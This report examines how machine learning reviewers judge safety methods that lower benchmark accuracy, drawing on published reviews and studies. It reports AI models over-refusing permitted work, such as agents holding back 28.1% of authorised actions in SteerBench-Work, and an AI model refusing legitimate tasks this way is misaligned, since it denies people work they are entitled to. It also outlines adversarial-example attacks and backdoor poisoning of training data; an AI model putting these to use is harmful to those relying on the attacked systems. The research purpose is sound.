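# How reviewers judge AI safety methods that lower benchmark accuracy

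## What these methods cost and how papers are judged

Some methods make an AI system harder to fool, more honest or less harmful, but also lower its score on the tests that researchers normally use to compare systems. When peer reviewers at conferences judge papers proposing such methods, they have to decide how much the lower score should matter.

A well-known example is *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which reports results for a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as ships, cats and trucks. With ordinary training, the network labelled 95.2% of the test photographs correctly. Training it to withstand deliberate tampering lowered that to 87.3%, but it still labelled 45.8% correctly after the strongest attack the researchers tried had slightly altered every photograph. Ordinary networks have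 essentially no such resistance. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for attack-resistant classifiers, a conventionally trained model scores 94.78% on unaltered photographs and 0.0% under attack.

A reviewer could see these figures as a step backwards because the new network makes more than two and a half times as many mistakes as the old one on ordinary photographs. The reviewer could instead focus on the attacked photographs, where accuracy rose from zero to nearly half. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reached that level against so broad a set of attacks. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues, published the paper in 2018.

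### Benchmarks and the two kinds of accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a fixed scoring method, so that researchers can compare results from different laboratories. The photographs above come from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 tiny images, 10,000 of which are for testing. A paper's headline number is the single benchmark score readers use to compare it with earlier work, and the state of the art is the best score reported so far on that benchmark.

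Evaluating a model against attacks requires two scores. Clean accuracy, which some papers call standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed to each input. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can usually shift each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker may also leave the image unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

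Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy because nobody can try every allowed change to an image. Researchers instead run an attack program and count the images the model still classifies correctly, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. To test all models the same way, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) adopted AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several attacks, and invited outsiders to try stronger ones. One defence that ICLR published in 2020 is listed on the RobustBench leaderboard with 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy. A reviewer who sees a large gain in robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy therefore has some reason to ask how hard the authors attacked their own model.

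The measured loss of clean accuracy in robust models depends on which ordinary models they are compared with. The leaderboard's top model, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, reaches 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is about one point below that of the ordinary model on the same leaderboard, but almost six points below the 99.5% that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes as the best ordinary result on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* also makes a more informative comparison, between robust models and ordinary models of the same or a similar design. In that comparison, the average loss of clean accuracy is 7.59 points on CIFAR-10 under the usual attack rule and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with a hundred classes.

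These averages are rough because, for about half of the models, Bunzel found no published ordinary score for the exact network and used a related network's instead. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-10 loss barely changes (7.92 points), while the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 13.96 points.

According to Bunzel, robustness papers almost always report the new model's clean and robust accuracy and compare it with earlier robust models, but they rarely report an ordinary model's accuracy. Readers therefore often cannot work out how much accuracy the method loses. Robustness researchers treat some loss as routine. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, attributes a modest fall in clean accuracy to "a common trade-off in adversarial training".

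### How adversarial training works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. An attacker with access to the network can make one with the same mathematical tools used to train it. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answer is, and calculus shows which way to change each pixel to increase that loss. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in that direction, pulls back any pixel that has changed more than allowed, and repeats. Researchers call this procedure projected gradient descent.

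Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training images, the program first attacks the network as it currently stands and then adjusts the network so that it gives the correct labels to the altered images. The next batch faces a fresh attack on the adjusted network. In their CIFAR-10 experiments Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps of size 2 within the limit of 8. In slightly simplified notation, their goal for the whole procedure is

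$$\min_{\theta}\;\underset{(x,\,y)}{\text{average}}\;\Bigl(\max_{\delta\,\in\,S}\; L(\theta;\; x+\delta,\; y)\Bigr)$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label.
- $\delta$ is the change the attacker makes, and $S$ is the set of changes the rule allows.
- $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- $L$ is the loss on the altered image $x+\delta$, and $\max$ means that the attacker picks the allowed change with the highest loss.
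- The average covers all the pairs of image and label that the source of the data could produce.
- $\min$ means that training looks for the parameters that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats adversarial training as an approximation to the ideal goal because, in practice, the average covers a finite set of training examples and the attack finds only an approximate maximum.

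Ordinary training minimises the same expression with $\delta$ fixed at zero, which removes the attacker. This difference partly explains why clean accuracy can fall. The worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss on the unaltered image, so reducing it also limits ordinary mistakes. But the training objective doesn't separately reward accuracy on unaltered images, and the network may have to misclassify some of them to protect others from attack. In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attacker assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. Larger networks did better, but researchers still dispute whether a good enough method could avoid the drop in clean accuracy altogether.

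### Safety training in language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but it does not make it reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests, so developers train it further. In the standard recipe, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people write example responses for the model to imitate. They then compare pairs of responses to the same request and mark which one is more helpful or less harmful. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. The developers then adjust the language model, by trial and error, towards responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

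Such training may make a model worse in other ways. The alignment tax is the general ability a model loses when it is trained to be safe, honest or helpful. For example, its score on a mathematics benchmark may fall. Some researchers call this a "safety tax" when the training is for safety. Over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, is a different problem that a mathematics benchmark would not detect. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process on a computer.

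Abstention means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. A model that abstains when it is unsure misses some questions it would have guessed correctly, which lowers its accuracy on a benchmark that only counts correct answers. More capable models are not automatically better at abstaining. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which models that write out their reasoning before answering had more trouble than other models in recognising unanswerable questions and declining to answer them.

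### Tradeoff curves

Most of these methods have a setting, such as the size of the attack used in training or when training stops, that controls the tradeoff between safety and accuracy. Suppose three image classifiers have the following scores (the numbers are invented).

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 20% |
| B | 88% | 50% |
| C | 86% | 45% |

Model C is dominated, which means that another model is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. B beats C on both, so someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to pick C. The choice between A and B depends on how much each score matters, because A is better on ordinary images and B is better under attack. The tradeoff curve, or Pareto frontier, consists of the best combinations of the two scores that a method can reach as its settings vary. If a method could produce only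 these three models, its curve would consist of A and B.

Real comparisons are messier, as in recent work on place recognition, where a robot or car works out where it is by finding the most similar picture in a database of images with known locations. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) took existing models that an attacker could defeat almost every time and trained them to resist. Before running any experiment, they decided to give up at most five points of clean accuracy on their validation images, which they used to choose among saved versions of a model. Within that limit, their method raised one model's accuracy under attack from zero to 47.3%. Plain adversarial training produced no usable version within the limit, and exceeded 47.3% only by losing about three times as much clean accuracy.

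Kira and colleagues also dropped the five-point limit on lost clean accuracy for plain adversarial training and compared its most robust version with their method on the test images. Against a weaker attack, the two were about equally robust, but the new method had some ten points more clean accuracy, so it effectively dominated. Against an attack twice as strong, plain adversarial training was six to nine points more robust, and neither method dominated. The result therefore depended on the attack strength the researchers chose. On two test sets whose images differ strongly from the training data, the loss of clean accuracy also exceeded the limit, reaching as much as 24 points.

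### How a conference reviews a paper

Machine learning conferences review papers on a fixed schedule. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at ICLR, where three to five reviewers usually read each paper. Each reviewer summarizes the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and writes questions for the authors. Reviewers also score the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution and give it an overall rating, which in 2024 and 2025 could be 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The authors then reply in a rebuttal, and the reviewers may change their scores.

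Kargaran and colleagues found that 75% of scores in the 2025 round stayed the same after rebuttals, 23% rose and about 1% fell. The changes were concentrated among borderline papers, where a small shift can decide the outcome. The conference accepted 55.7% of the papers whose average rating rose and 7.8% of those whose rating did not change. Better papers may also be easier to defend, so these figures do not show that the rebuttals caused the acceptances. They suggest, however, that a reviewer's first impression of a lower benchmark score is hard to change.

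An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The average score does not determine that recommendation. *Refining the Review Cycle*, from another leading conference, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), describes a 2026 trial in which area chairs tell authors before the rebuttal which concerns are critical and which they can ignore. One of its examples of a critical concern is a missing baseline, meaning that the paper lacks an important comparison with an existing method.

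Official reviewing instructions allow reviewers to accept a paper whose method lowers accuracy. In its 2026 guide, ICLR tells reviewers that falling short of the state of the art is not in itself a reason to reject. NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality, and says in its handbook that authors should generally be rewarded, not penalized, for being open about their work's limitations. But when judging significance, NeurIPS reviewers must also consider whether the paper handles a difficult task better than previous work did, and it isn't obvious what "better" means when one score has risen and another has fallen.

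Outsiders can check how reviewers use this freedom because ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. NeurIPS publishes reviews of accepted papers but lets authors choose whether to release those of rejected ones, so its public record over-represents accepted papers. The 2026 ICLR round needs separate treatment because, after a data scrape that exploited a vulnerability, ICLR (2026) returned all scores to their values before the rebuttal and froze the discussion. It also gave every paper a new area chair, who had to estimate how the discussion would have ended.

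There are three main views of what a reviewer should do when a safety method lowers the main benchmark score: count the loss against the paper, accept it as worthwhile, or ask the authors to report the full tradeoff curve. People who hold these views disagree about whether robust image classifiers must lose accuracy, whether safety training lowers language models' scores, whether accuracy scores penalise honesty, and how to compare two tradeoff curves fairly.

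## What published reviews show

Some reviewers count lost accuracy against a paper. The clearest published example is in the NeurIPS reviews of *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2020), a paper about image classifiers that must learn new classes from a handful of labelled pictures. Researchers often train such classifiers by meta-learning, which means giving them many small practice tasks. In each task, the classifier adapts to a few labelled "support" images and then labels some "query" images. The paper's method attacks the query images during training. The resulting classifiers were far more robust than ordinary ones, but much less accurate on unaltered images.

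Reviewer 4 leaned slightly towards rejection and gave the loss of clean accuracy as one of the main reasons. The reviewer knew that adversarial training causes such a loss but thought it was "usually small and not very significant". In this paper it sometimes reached almost 15 to 20 points, which the reviewer thought made the method much less useful in practice. The reviewer also found the idea too simple, wanted a better explanation of why the authors attacked only the query images, and disliked having to compare results across many small tables.

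A loss of 15 to 20 points is well above the average that Bunzel found for robust models on CIFAR-10, but close to the average on CIFAR-100.

Reviewer 5 asked why the new method reached only 57.87% on unaltered images when an ordinary classifier reached 73.01%. The reviewer suggested judging both by the average of clean and robust accuracy. The new method still scored higher on that average, 44.69% to 36.51%, but its lead was smaller than on robust accuracy alone, where it scored about 31.5% and the ordinary classifier almost zero. The reviewer argued for the average on the grounds that an attacker can either alter an image or leave it alone. But robust accuracy already allows for an attacker who leaves some images alone. The plain average assumes that half of all images come from an attacker. If only one image in ten came from an attacker, the ordinary classifier would label about 66% of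 all images correctly and the new method about 55%.

The area chair, whose report NeurIPS published alongside the reviews, recommended acceptance, mainly because of the extensive experiments. The authors had agreed in their rebuttal that the accuracy loss was an obstacle to using the method, and pointed out that adversarial training has the same problem elsewhere. The area chair thought it was fair to ask the authors to acknowledge and discuss this obstacle, but not to expect one paper to overcome it completely.

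The area chair also noted that the new method was more robust than competing robust methods and had better clean accuracy. The loss of about 15 points of clean accuracy was relative to an ordinary classifier.

### Reactions to tradeoff curves

A reviewer who sees a whole tradeoff curve can still object to it. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* proposed a way to adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy after training, which normally requires training another network. Its network takes an extra input between 0 and 1 that controls how much weight attacked images get compared with unaltered ones. Training varies this number so that the user can later pick any value. The authors could then plot the two kinds of accuracy against each other across many settings.

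In the NeurIPS reviews of *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (2020), Reviewer 3 said the plots of robust accuracy against clean accuracy "nicely summarize the big picture". Reviewer 4 saw a weakness in the same plots, because robust accuracy hardly changed while clean accuracy was low, then dropped suddenly once clean accuracy passed a certain level. The reviewer concluded that the method "did not really address the trade-off issue" and had merely combined several networks into one.

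This objection seems to fall outside the paper's aim, which was to let users move along the curve without retraining. A method can do that well even if the curve is steep. The objection would be stronger if separately trained networks gave a clearly better curve. Reviewers 2 and 3 said the single network performed about as well as separately trained ones, although Reviewer 2 noticed some settings where retraining still helped. After the rebuttal, Reviewer 4 called the idea very novel and raised the score to 6, a weak accept.

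Reviewer 1 doubted that a small number of sampled settings gave a good enough picture of the balance. Reviewer 2 asked how a user should choose a setting, and suggested testing the method on medical images, where a person could decide how aggressive the classifier should be. Reviewer 4 also pointed out that the authors had tested the network with the same attack they used to train it, and recommended a stronger one, for example forty attack steps in testing after ten in training. A stronger attack would change the shape of the curve if it lowered robust accuracy more at some settings than at others.

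One NeurIPS reviewer of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) explicitly asked for a curve. The paper reported that adversarial training makes models more vulnerable to backdoor attacks, in which someone slips altered examples into the training data so that a small pattern, the trigger, later makes the model give the answer the attacker chose. The trade-off was therefore with a different kind of security, and clean accuracy played little part in the dispute.

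Reviewer 2 complained that the results covered only ordinary models and fully robust ones. The reviewer also wanted models with 10%, 20% and 30% robust accuracy, and wrote that "a curve with some reasonable resolution is needed". With only two points, a reader cannot tell whether a little robustness already makes a model more vulnerable to backdoors or whether this happens only at high robustness.

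The authors ran more experiments for their rebuttal. Reviewer 2 raised their score only to 5 (weak reject) because the new results still did not show the stage at which the backdoor partly succeeds. Reviewer 3 was by then convinced that the tradeoff was real. But they agreed that the authors could explore how it varied with the degree of robustness, and lowered their score to a weak accept.

NeurIPS accepted the paper even though one reviewer still favoured rejection because of the missing curve. The area chair's main condition was that the authors reorganise the paper around a clearer explanation, namely that robust models rely on different features of an image and therefore pick up certain triggers more readily. The area chair also told them to take account of the points in the reviews, but did not mention the curve separately.

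### Papers about the tradeoff itself

Some papers study the conflict between accuracy and robustness without offering a practical method. ICLR 2019 accepted one of the best known, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues). Its abstract presents as the main finding that training robust models may reduce standard accuracy. Reviewers evidently did not consider the loss of accuracy a reason to reject a paper meant to explain it.

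A year later, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argued the opposite, that the two goals need not conflict on standard image benchmarks. In the NeurIPS reviews, Reviewer 3 found the theory interesting but thought it unfortunate that the authors had not provided a way to train a model that was both robust and accurate. The authors had tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, but the reviewer did not consider this a solution. Reviewer 3 also doubted that the main claim was new, pointed to results that seemed inconsistent with it, and kept the same rating after the rebuttal.

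Reviewer 1 had a similar worry at first, because the classifier in the authors' proof would need access to all the training data whenever it labelled an image. The authors replied that they meant to provide theory, not necessarily something people could deploy. Reviewer 1 accepted this and raised the score. The NeurIPS area chair also judged the paper as theory and experiment, and praised its "novel and solid contributions".

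The two reviewers disagreed about what a paper on the tradeoff has to contribute. Reviewer 3 wanted a better model, while Reviewer 1 was satisfied with a better understanding of why existing models fall short. Papers on new safety methods could meet the same disagreement. If a method loses accuracy but researchers learn something from it, a reviewer like Reviewer 1 has a reason to accept the paper, though a reviewer like Reviewer 3 may not see that as a reason.

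### Reviews at ICLR

A limited search of ICLR's fuller public record found no reviewer objecting to lost accuracy in a rejected paper. Such objections may well exist, since the 2024 and 2025 rounds alone produced about 74,000 reviews.

The ICLR reviews of robustness papers found for this report contain other complaints. A dataset on Hugging Face, a website for sharing data and models, has reviews from the 2020 round. It includes three submissions about robustness but does not record the final decisions.

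One submission was about networks mathematically guaranteed to resist small changes to an image. The reviewer found the analysis confusing and wanted a comparison with earlier results, which were often better. Another submission proposed a method that needs little computation to make networks resist random noise. Its reviewer liked the idea but gave it a weak reject because the authors had not compared it with the best existing methods.

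The third submission proposed a way to ease the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, and reported higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The reviewer recommended rejection because the experiments used a weak attack and small datasets, and the adversarial training baseline used attacks computed in advance instead of fresh ones for each batch. Because the attack and baseline were weak, the reviewer had no reason to trust that the method avoided the tradeoff.

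A second dataset on Hugging Face lists an ICLR submission whose abstract claims better robustness "without accuracy drop on clean data". ICLR rejected the paper despite this claim. The dataset gives no reviews for the paper, so the reasons are unknown.

Reviewers questioned the strength of the attacks in four of seven papers (four NeurIPS papers from 2020 and three ICLR submissions in the first dataset) and objected to a method's lost clean accuracy in one. Seven papers are far too few to estimate how common either complaint is. Still, these reviewers seem to have worried more about whether the robustness was real than about the lost accuracy, which makes sense because stronger attacks have broken many published defences.

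### What larger studies measured

Kargaran and colleagues looked for the strengths and weaknesses that best predict a reviewer's rating. They took 4,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and 2025, spread evenly across rebuttal outcomes, and used GPT-4o to sort the comments in each review into categories such as novelty, experiments and results.

The researchers used these categories and the length of the comments to predict the rating each reviewer gave before the rebuttal. They divided the ratings into four groups: 1 or 3, 5, 6, and 8 or 10. Their statistical model calculates a weighted sum of a review's features for each group and predicts the group with the highest total. The table shows the average absolute value of each feature's weight across the groups.

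| Feature of the review | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Weakness: novelty and contribution | 0.47 |
| Weakness: experiments and evaluation | 0.32 |
| Length of the weaknesses section | 0.25 |
| Strength: writing and presentation | 0.23 |
| Weakness: methodology and technical soundness | 0.23 |
| Weakness: motivation | 0.20 |
| Strength: methodology and technical soundness | 0.20 |
| Length of the strengths section | 0.19 |
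| Strength: results | 0.19 |
| Strength: experiments and evaluation | 0.18 |
| Strength: novelty and contribution | 0.18 |

Complaints about novelty had the largest weight, followed by complaints about experiments. The most common complaints about novelty were overlap with earlier work, lack of originality and no clear contribution. On experiments, reviewers most often objected to weak or missing baselines, too few datasets, poor reproducibility and missing ablation tests, in which researchers remove one part of a method to see whether it matters. GPT-4o could also label a paper's results as a weakness, for example because the gains were marginal, but this category is not among the top features.

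That is some evidence against the idea that reviewers mainly reward high scores, but it is weak evidence about safety methods because Kargaran and colleagues did not separate papers that trade accuracy for safety from the rest. GPT-4o might also have classified complaints about lost accuracy under experiments or methodology. And because the researchers put all features on a common scale, a rare complaint tends to get a small weight even if it badly hurts the papers that receive it.

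The model was also only moderately good at predicting ratings. On a measure from 0 to 1, it scored 0.49 with all the features and 0.43 with only the lengths of the comments. Most of its predictive power therefore came from how much the reviewer wrote under strengths and weaknesses. Kargaran and colleagues describe the results as correlations, which cannot show that a particular criticism caused a low rating.

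Many language processing conferences use a shared system called ACL Rolling Review, whose guidelines list shortcuts that reviewers should not use to dismiss a paper, such as objecting that its results do not surpass the state of the art. *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies these shortcuts using 684 reviews of 476 papers from the system's 2022 data. GPT-4 picked out 1,776 passages that might contain a shortcut, and experts labelled 500 of them.

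The labels cover 16 kinds of shortcut. The most common was asking for extra experiments without properly justifying the request. The next most common were saying that a paper was not novel enough and complaining about language errors. The objection about the state of the art was not among these three.

The dataset cannot show how often reviewers use each shortcut overall, because GPT-4 had already selected passages that looked suspicious. The experts also found the passages hard to classify. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the two main annotators was 0.31 with the original guidelines and 0.52 after two rounds of improvements.

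Objecting to lost clean accuracy is also different from demanding a record score, because a new defence can be the most robust yet and still be much less accurate than an ordinary model. Purkayastha and colleagues define lazy thinking as dismissing work on superficial grounds, without substantial evidence. Reviewer 4 of the few-shot paper cited specific results and explained why the loss mattered in practice, so would probably not fit that definition. A reviewer who wrote only that the accuracy was below the state of the art would fit it much better.

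The strongest evidence that high scores matter in machine learning comes from papers rather than reviews. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence and marked every quality presented as desirable.

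Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Only 2% mentioned possible negative effects of the work. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the researchers had looked specifically for such ethical principles.

Birhane and colleagues argue that highly cited papers show what authors believe the community values, because authors write them to persuade reviewers from that community. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Their study includes no reviews or rejected papers, and highly cited papers may differ in many ways from ordinary submissions.

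"Performance" is also a broad term, since authors who boast of high robust accuracy are promoting performance even if clean accuracy has fallen. A later coding scheme, from *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), has the same problem. It has ten categories, which three of the paper's authors developed by reading 100 abstracts. Performance is one category, and fairness, bias, privacy and ethics share another, but neither safety nor robustness has its own. Research of this kind can show that authors care about good results, but not which result they would give up for another.

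### Limits of the public record

All four NeurIPS papers from 2020 were accepted despite objections to their lost accuracy, but such objections may have led to the rejection of other papers. NeurIPS published reviews only for accepted papers that year, so the reviews of any rejected papers would have stayed private.

Some researchers have since chosen to release the reviews of their rejected papers, but these reviews do not fill this gap. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to use the public NeurIPS reviews from 2024 in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, but found the sample too selective to support general conclusions. They based their main analysis on ICLR instead.

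Even a complete record would be hard to interpret because decisions depend partly on who reviews a paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues measured this at NeurIPS 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They sent a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees each, without telling the committees. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 (23.0%). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on about 35% of them.

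Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of these were papers that area chairs had marked as borderline, and the disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if nearby recommendations count as agreement. But in 24 cases, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. A different committee could easily have rejected the few-shot or backdoor paper, so a single decision is weak evidence of how much any one criticism mattered.

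Average review scores are hard to compare between research areas. Xu and colleagues sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into 219 topics and found that papers with the same average score had different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. Among papers with an average of about 5.0 in 2026, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by 6.18 percentage points.

Some differences were much larger. Among papers scoring about 5.0 over all six years, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. This comparison exaggerates the usual effect because it uses the extremes. Xu and colleagues also warn that equal scores need not mean equal quality, so the gaps do not prove that ICLR treats any topic unfairly. But the gaps make it risky to infer a penalty for safety methods from the scores or acceptance rates of safety papers.

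Their figures for hallucination mitigation, which aims to stop language models from stating falsehoods, illustrate the difficulty. ICLR accepted 41.0% of these papers in 2025, compared with 32.2% of all papers, and 28.7% in 2026, compared with 28.5% of all papers. Reviewers did not shun the topic, but these rates could easily hide a penalty for papers whose methods lowered accuracy. Many methods for reducing false statements may also raise benchmark scores, and Xu and colleagues count the topic among a group of fast-growing ones that did better than average.

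### An experiment that could isolate the effect

None of these studies had reviewers judge the same paper with and without the accuracy loss shown, which would directly test how the loss affects their judgment. Such a test could take most of its design from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

Researchers would take real submissions that propose robust models and prepare two versions of each. Both would report the clean and robust accuracy of the new model and of earlier robust models. Only one would also include an ordinary model of the same design, so that reviewers could see how much accuracy the method loses. The rest of the text, including the abstract, would have to be identical. Neither version would contain false results, and the one without the ordinary model would resemble most robustness papers, which according to Bunzel rarely report that comparison.

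The organisers would then assign reviewers to the two versions at random, without telling them about the experiment. Comparing two versions of the same paper removes differences in topic and quality, and random assignment prevents strict reviewers from systematically getting one version. The organisers could compare the overall ratings and the scores for soundness and contribution, and count how many reviewers mention the loss. A third version with a full tradeoff curve would show whether the curve affects reviewers' judgements.

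The experiment would need a fair number of papers because committees often disagree anyway. If they disagree about 23% of papers, as in 2021, about 180 papers would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point fall in the acceptance rate at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a five-point fall would take about 720. Comparing ratings instead of decisions would probably require fewer papers, since a small change of opinion can alter a rating without altering the decision.

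A conference could also keep authors who took part from losing a place because their reviewers happened to see the less favourable version. It could use the rule NeurIPS applied in 2021, which accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless someone found a fatal flaw. That rule raised the overall acceptance rate from 24.6% to 25.6%.

Experienced reviewers already know roughly how accurate ordinary models are on common benchmarks, so they may work out the loss themselves or ask the authors for the missing comparison. The two versions would then receive similar ratings even if reviewers care a great deal about accuracy. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing fictional papers in which the gain in robustness stays the same and the loss of clean accuracy is either 2 or 15 points. They could not submit invented results to a real conference, so they would need volunteers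 who knew they were in a study, and people may be more forgiving when no actual decision depends on their review.

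## The case for counting lost accuracy against a paper

Reviewers can give four reasons for marking a safety paper down for lost accuracy. A model can be perfectly safe but useless, the loss in accuracy is often more certain than the gain in safety, people may not adopt a method that makes their models less accurate, and strict reviewing may push researchers towards better methods.

### Useless models can be safe

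A classifier that labeled every picture "ship" would ignore the picture, so no attacker could change its answer. The CIFAR-10 test set contains 1,000 pictures from each of ten classes, so this classifier would get the same 1,000 of the 10,000 right with or without an attack. The table compares it with the ordinary network on RobustBench and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

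| Classifier | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack | Share of correct labels lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9,478 | 0 | 100% |
| Adversarially trained network | 8,730 | 4,580 | 48% |
| Always answers "ship" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

Judged only by how rarely an attack changes a correct answer, the useless classifier is the best of the three.

Robustness researchers can reply that they report robust accuracy for this reason, since the useless classifier scores 10% on it, far below the adversarially trained network. But reviewers can tell little from robust accuracy about how much clean accuracy a method gave up. A network with 45.8% robust accuracy could have 87% clean accuracy or 50%, so reviewers need both numbers. The example doesn't show how many points of clean accuracy are worth a point of robust accuracy.

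The equivalent for language models is refusing everything, which *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes as harmless but useless. The test contains 250 safe questions, such as where to buy a can of coke, that resemble unsafe ones. It also has 200 unsafe questions, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". A model that refused everything would pass on all 200 unsafe questions and fail on all 250 safe ones.

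In 2023, some models came close to this. With its original system prompt (standing instructions it receives before the user's message), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Mistral's 7B model refused almost none of the safe questions, but it also complied with more unsafe requests than any other model tested. GPT-4 did well on both counts, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe questions and failing to refuse only one of the unsafe ones.

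Current models do much better on simple requests, and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that the XSTest questions may be getting too easy for the best of them. In tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model without a system prompt refused none of the harmless requests and responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat website, it refused 0.34% of the harmless requests and responded harmlessly to 99.53% of the harmful ones. The system prompt therefore improved safety by nearly five percentage points and raised over-refusal by about a third of a point. These tests left out the separate filters that Anthropic adds in production, which block many more harmless requests.

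Over-refusal is still common on harder decisions. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) contains 106 workplace scenarios in which an AI agent is about to do something consequential, such as sending a debt notice. The model must decide whether the agent should go ahead or wait for a human. A model that always chose to wait would score 47.2%, and one that always chose to go ahead would score 52.8%.

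Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models wrongly held back 28.1% of the authorised actions and allowed only 1.0% of the unsafe ones. The worst of them held back 80.4% of the authorised actions and scored 58.5% overall, not much more than a rule that ignores the evidence would score. It allowed no unsafe actions, so a benchmark that counted only unsafe actions allowed would have given it a perfect score.

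The exact rates depend on which actions count as authorised. The majority vote of three other raters matched 87.7% of the benchmark's labels, and using the raters' majority labels instead raises over-refusal to 41.1%. The authorised cases may also have been harder to judge. But the models erred mostly towards caution under either set of labels.

A model can refuse a lot without being good at recognising danger. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 questions about protein design. The tasks were similar throughout, but some involved ordinary human proteins and others toxins or dangerous pathogens. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To measure how well each model told the questions apart, the researchers used a statistic called Youden's J:

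$$J = \text{share of risky requests refused} - \text{share of harmless requests refused}$$

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything ($1-1$) or answers everything ($0-0$). Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate.

Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates, where 1 means identical rankings. If a paper reports only that its model now refuses more harmful requests, a reviewer cannot tell whether the model has become better at recognising them or just refuses more requests in general.

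This is a good reason to demand an over-refusal score, but a weaker reason to object when safety training lowers a mathematics score, since a model can get worse at algebra without refusing anything.

### A certain cost and an uncertain benefit

The loss of clean accuracy is certain, but a stronger attack may later erase the gain in robustness. If a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that someone will find an attack that wipes out a gain of 45.8 points, the expected gain is about 23 points.

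Such doubts have a historical basis. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had recently published. All thirteen were much weaker than their papers claimed, and most gave no real protection, even though nearly all the original papers had already tried attacks designed for their own defence.

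Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so their result does not show what share of all defences would fail. But they did not select the defences by whether the attacks worked. They also contacted the original authors, who acknowledged that the attacks worked in every case but one, where nobody replied.

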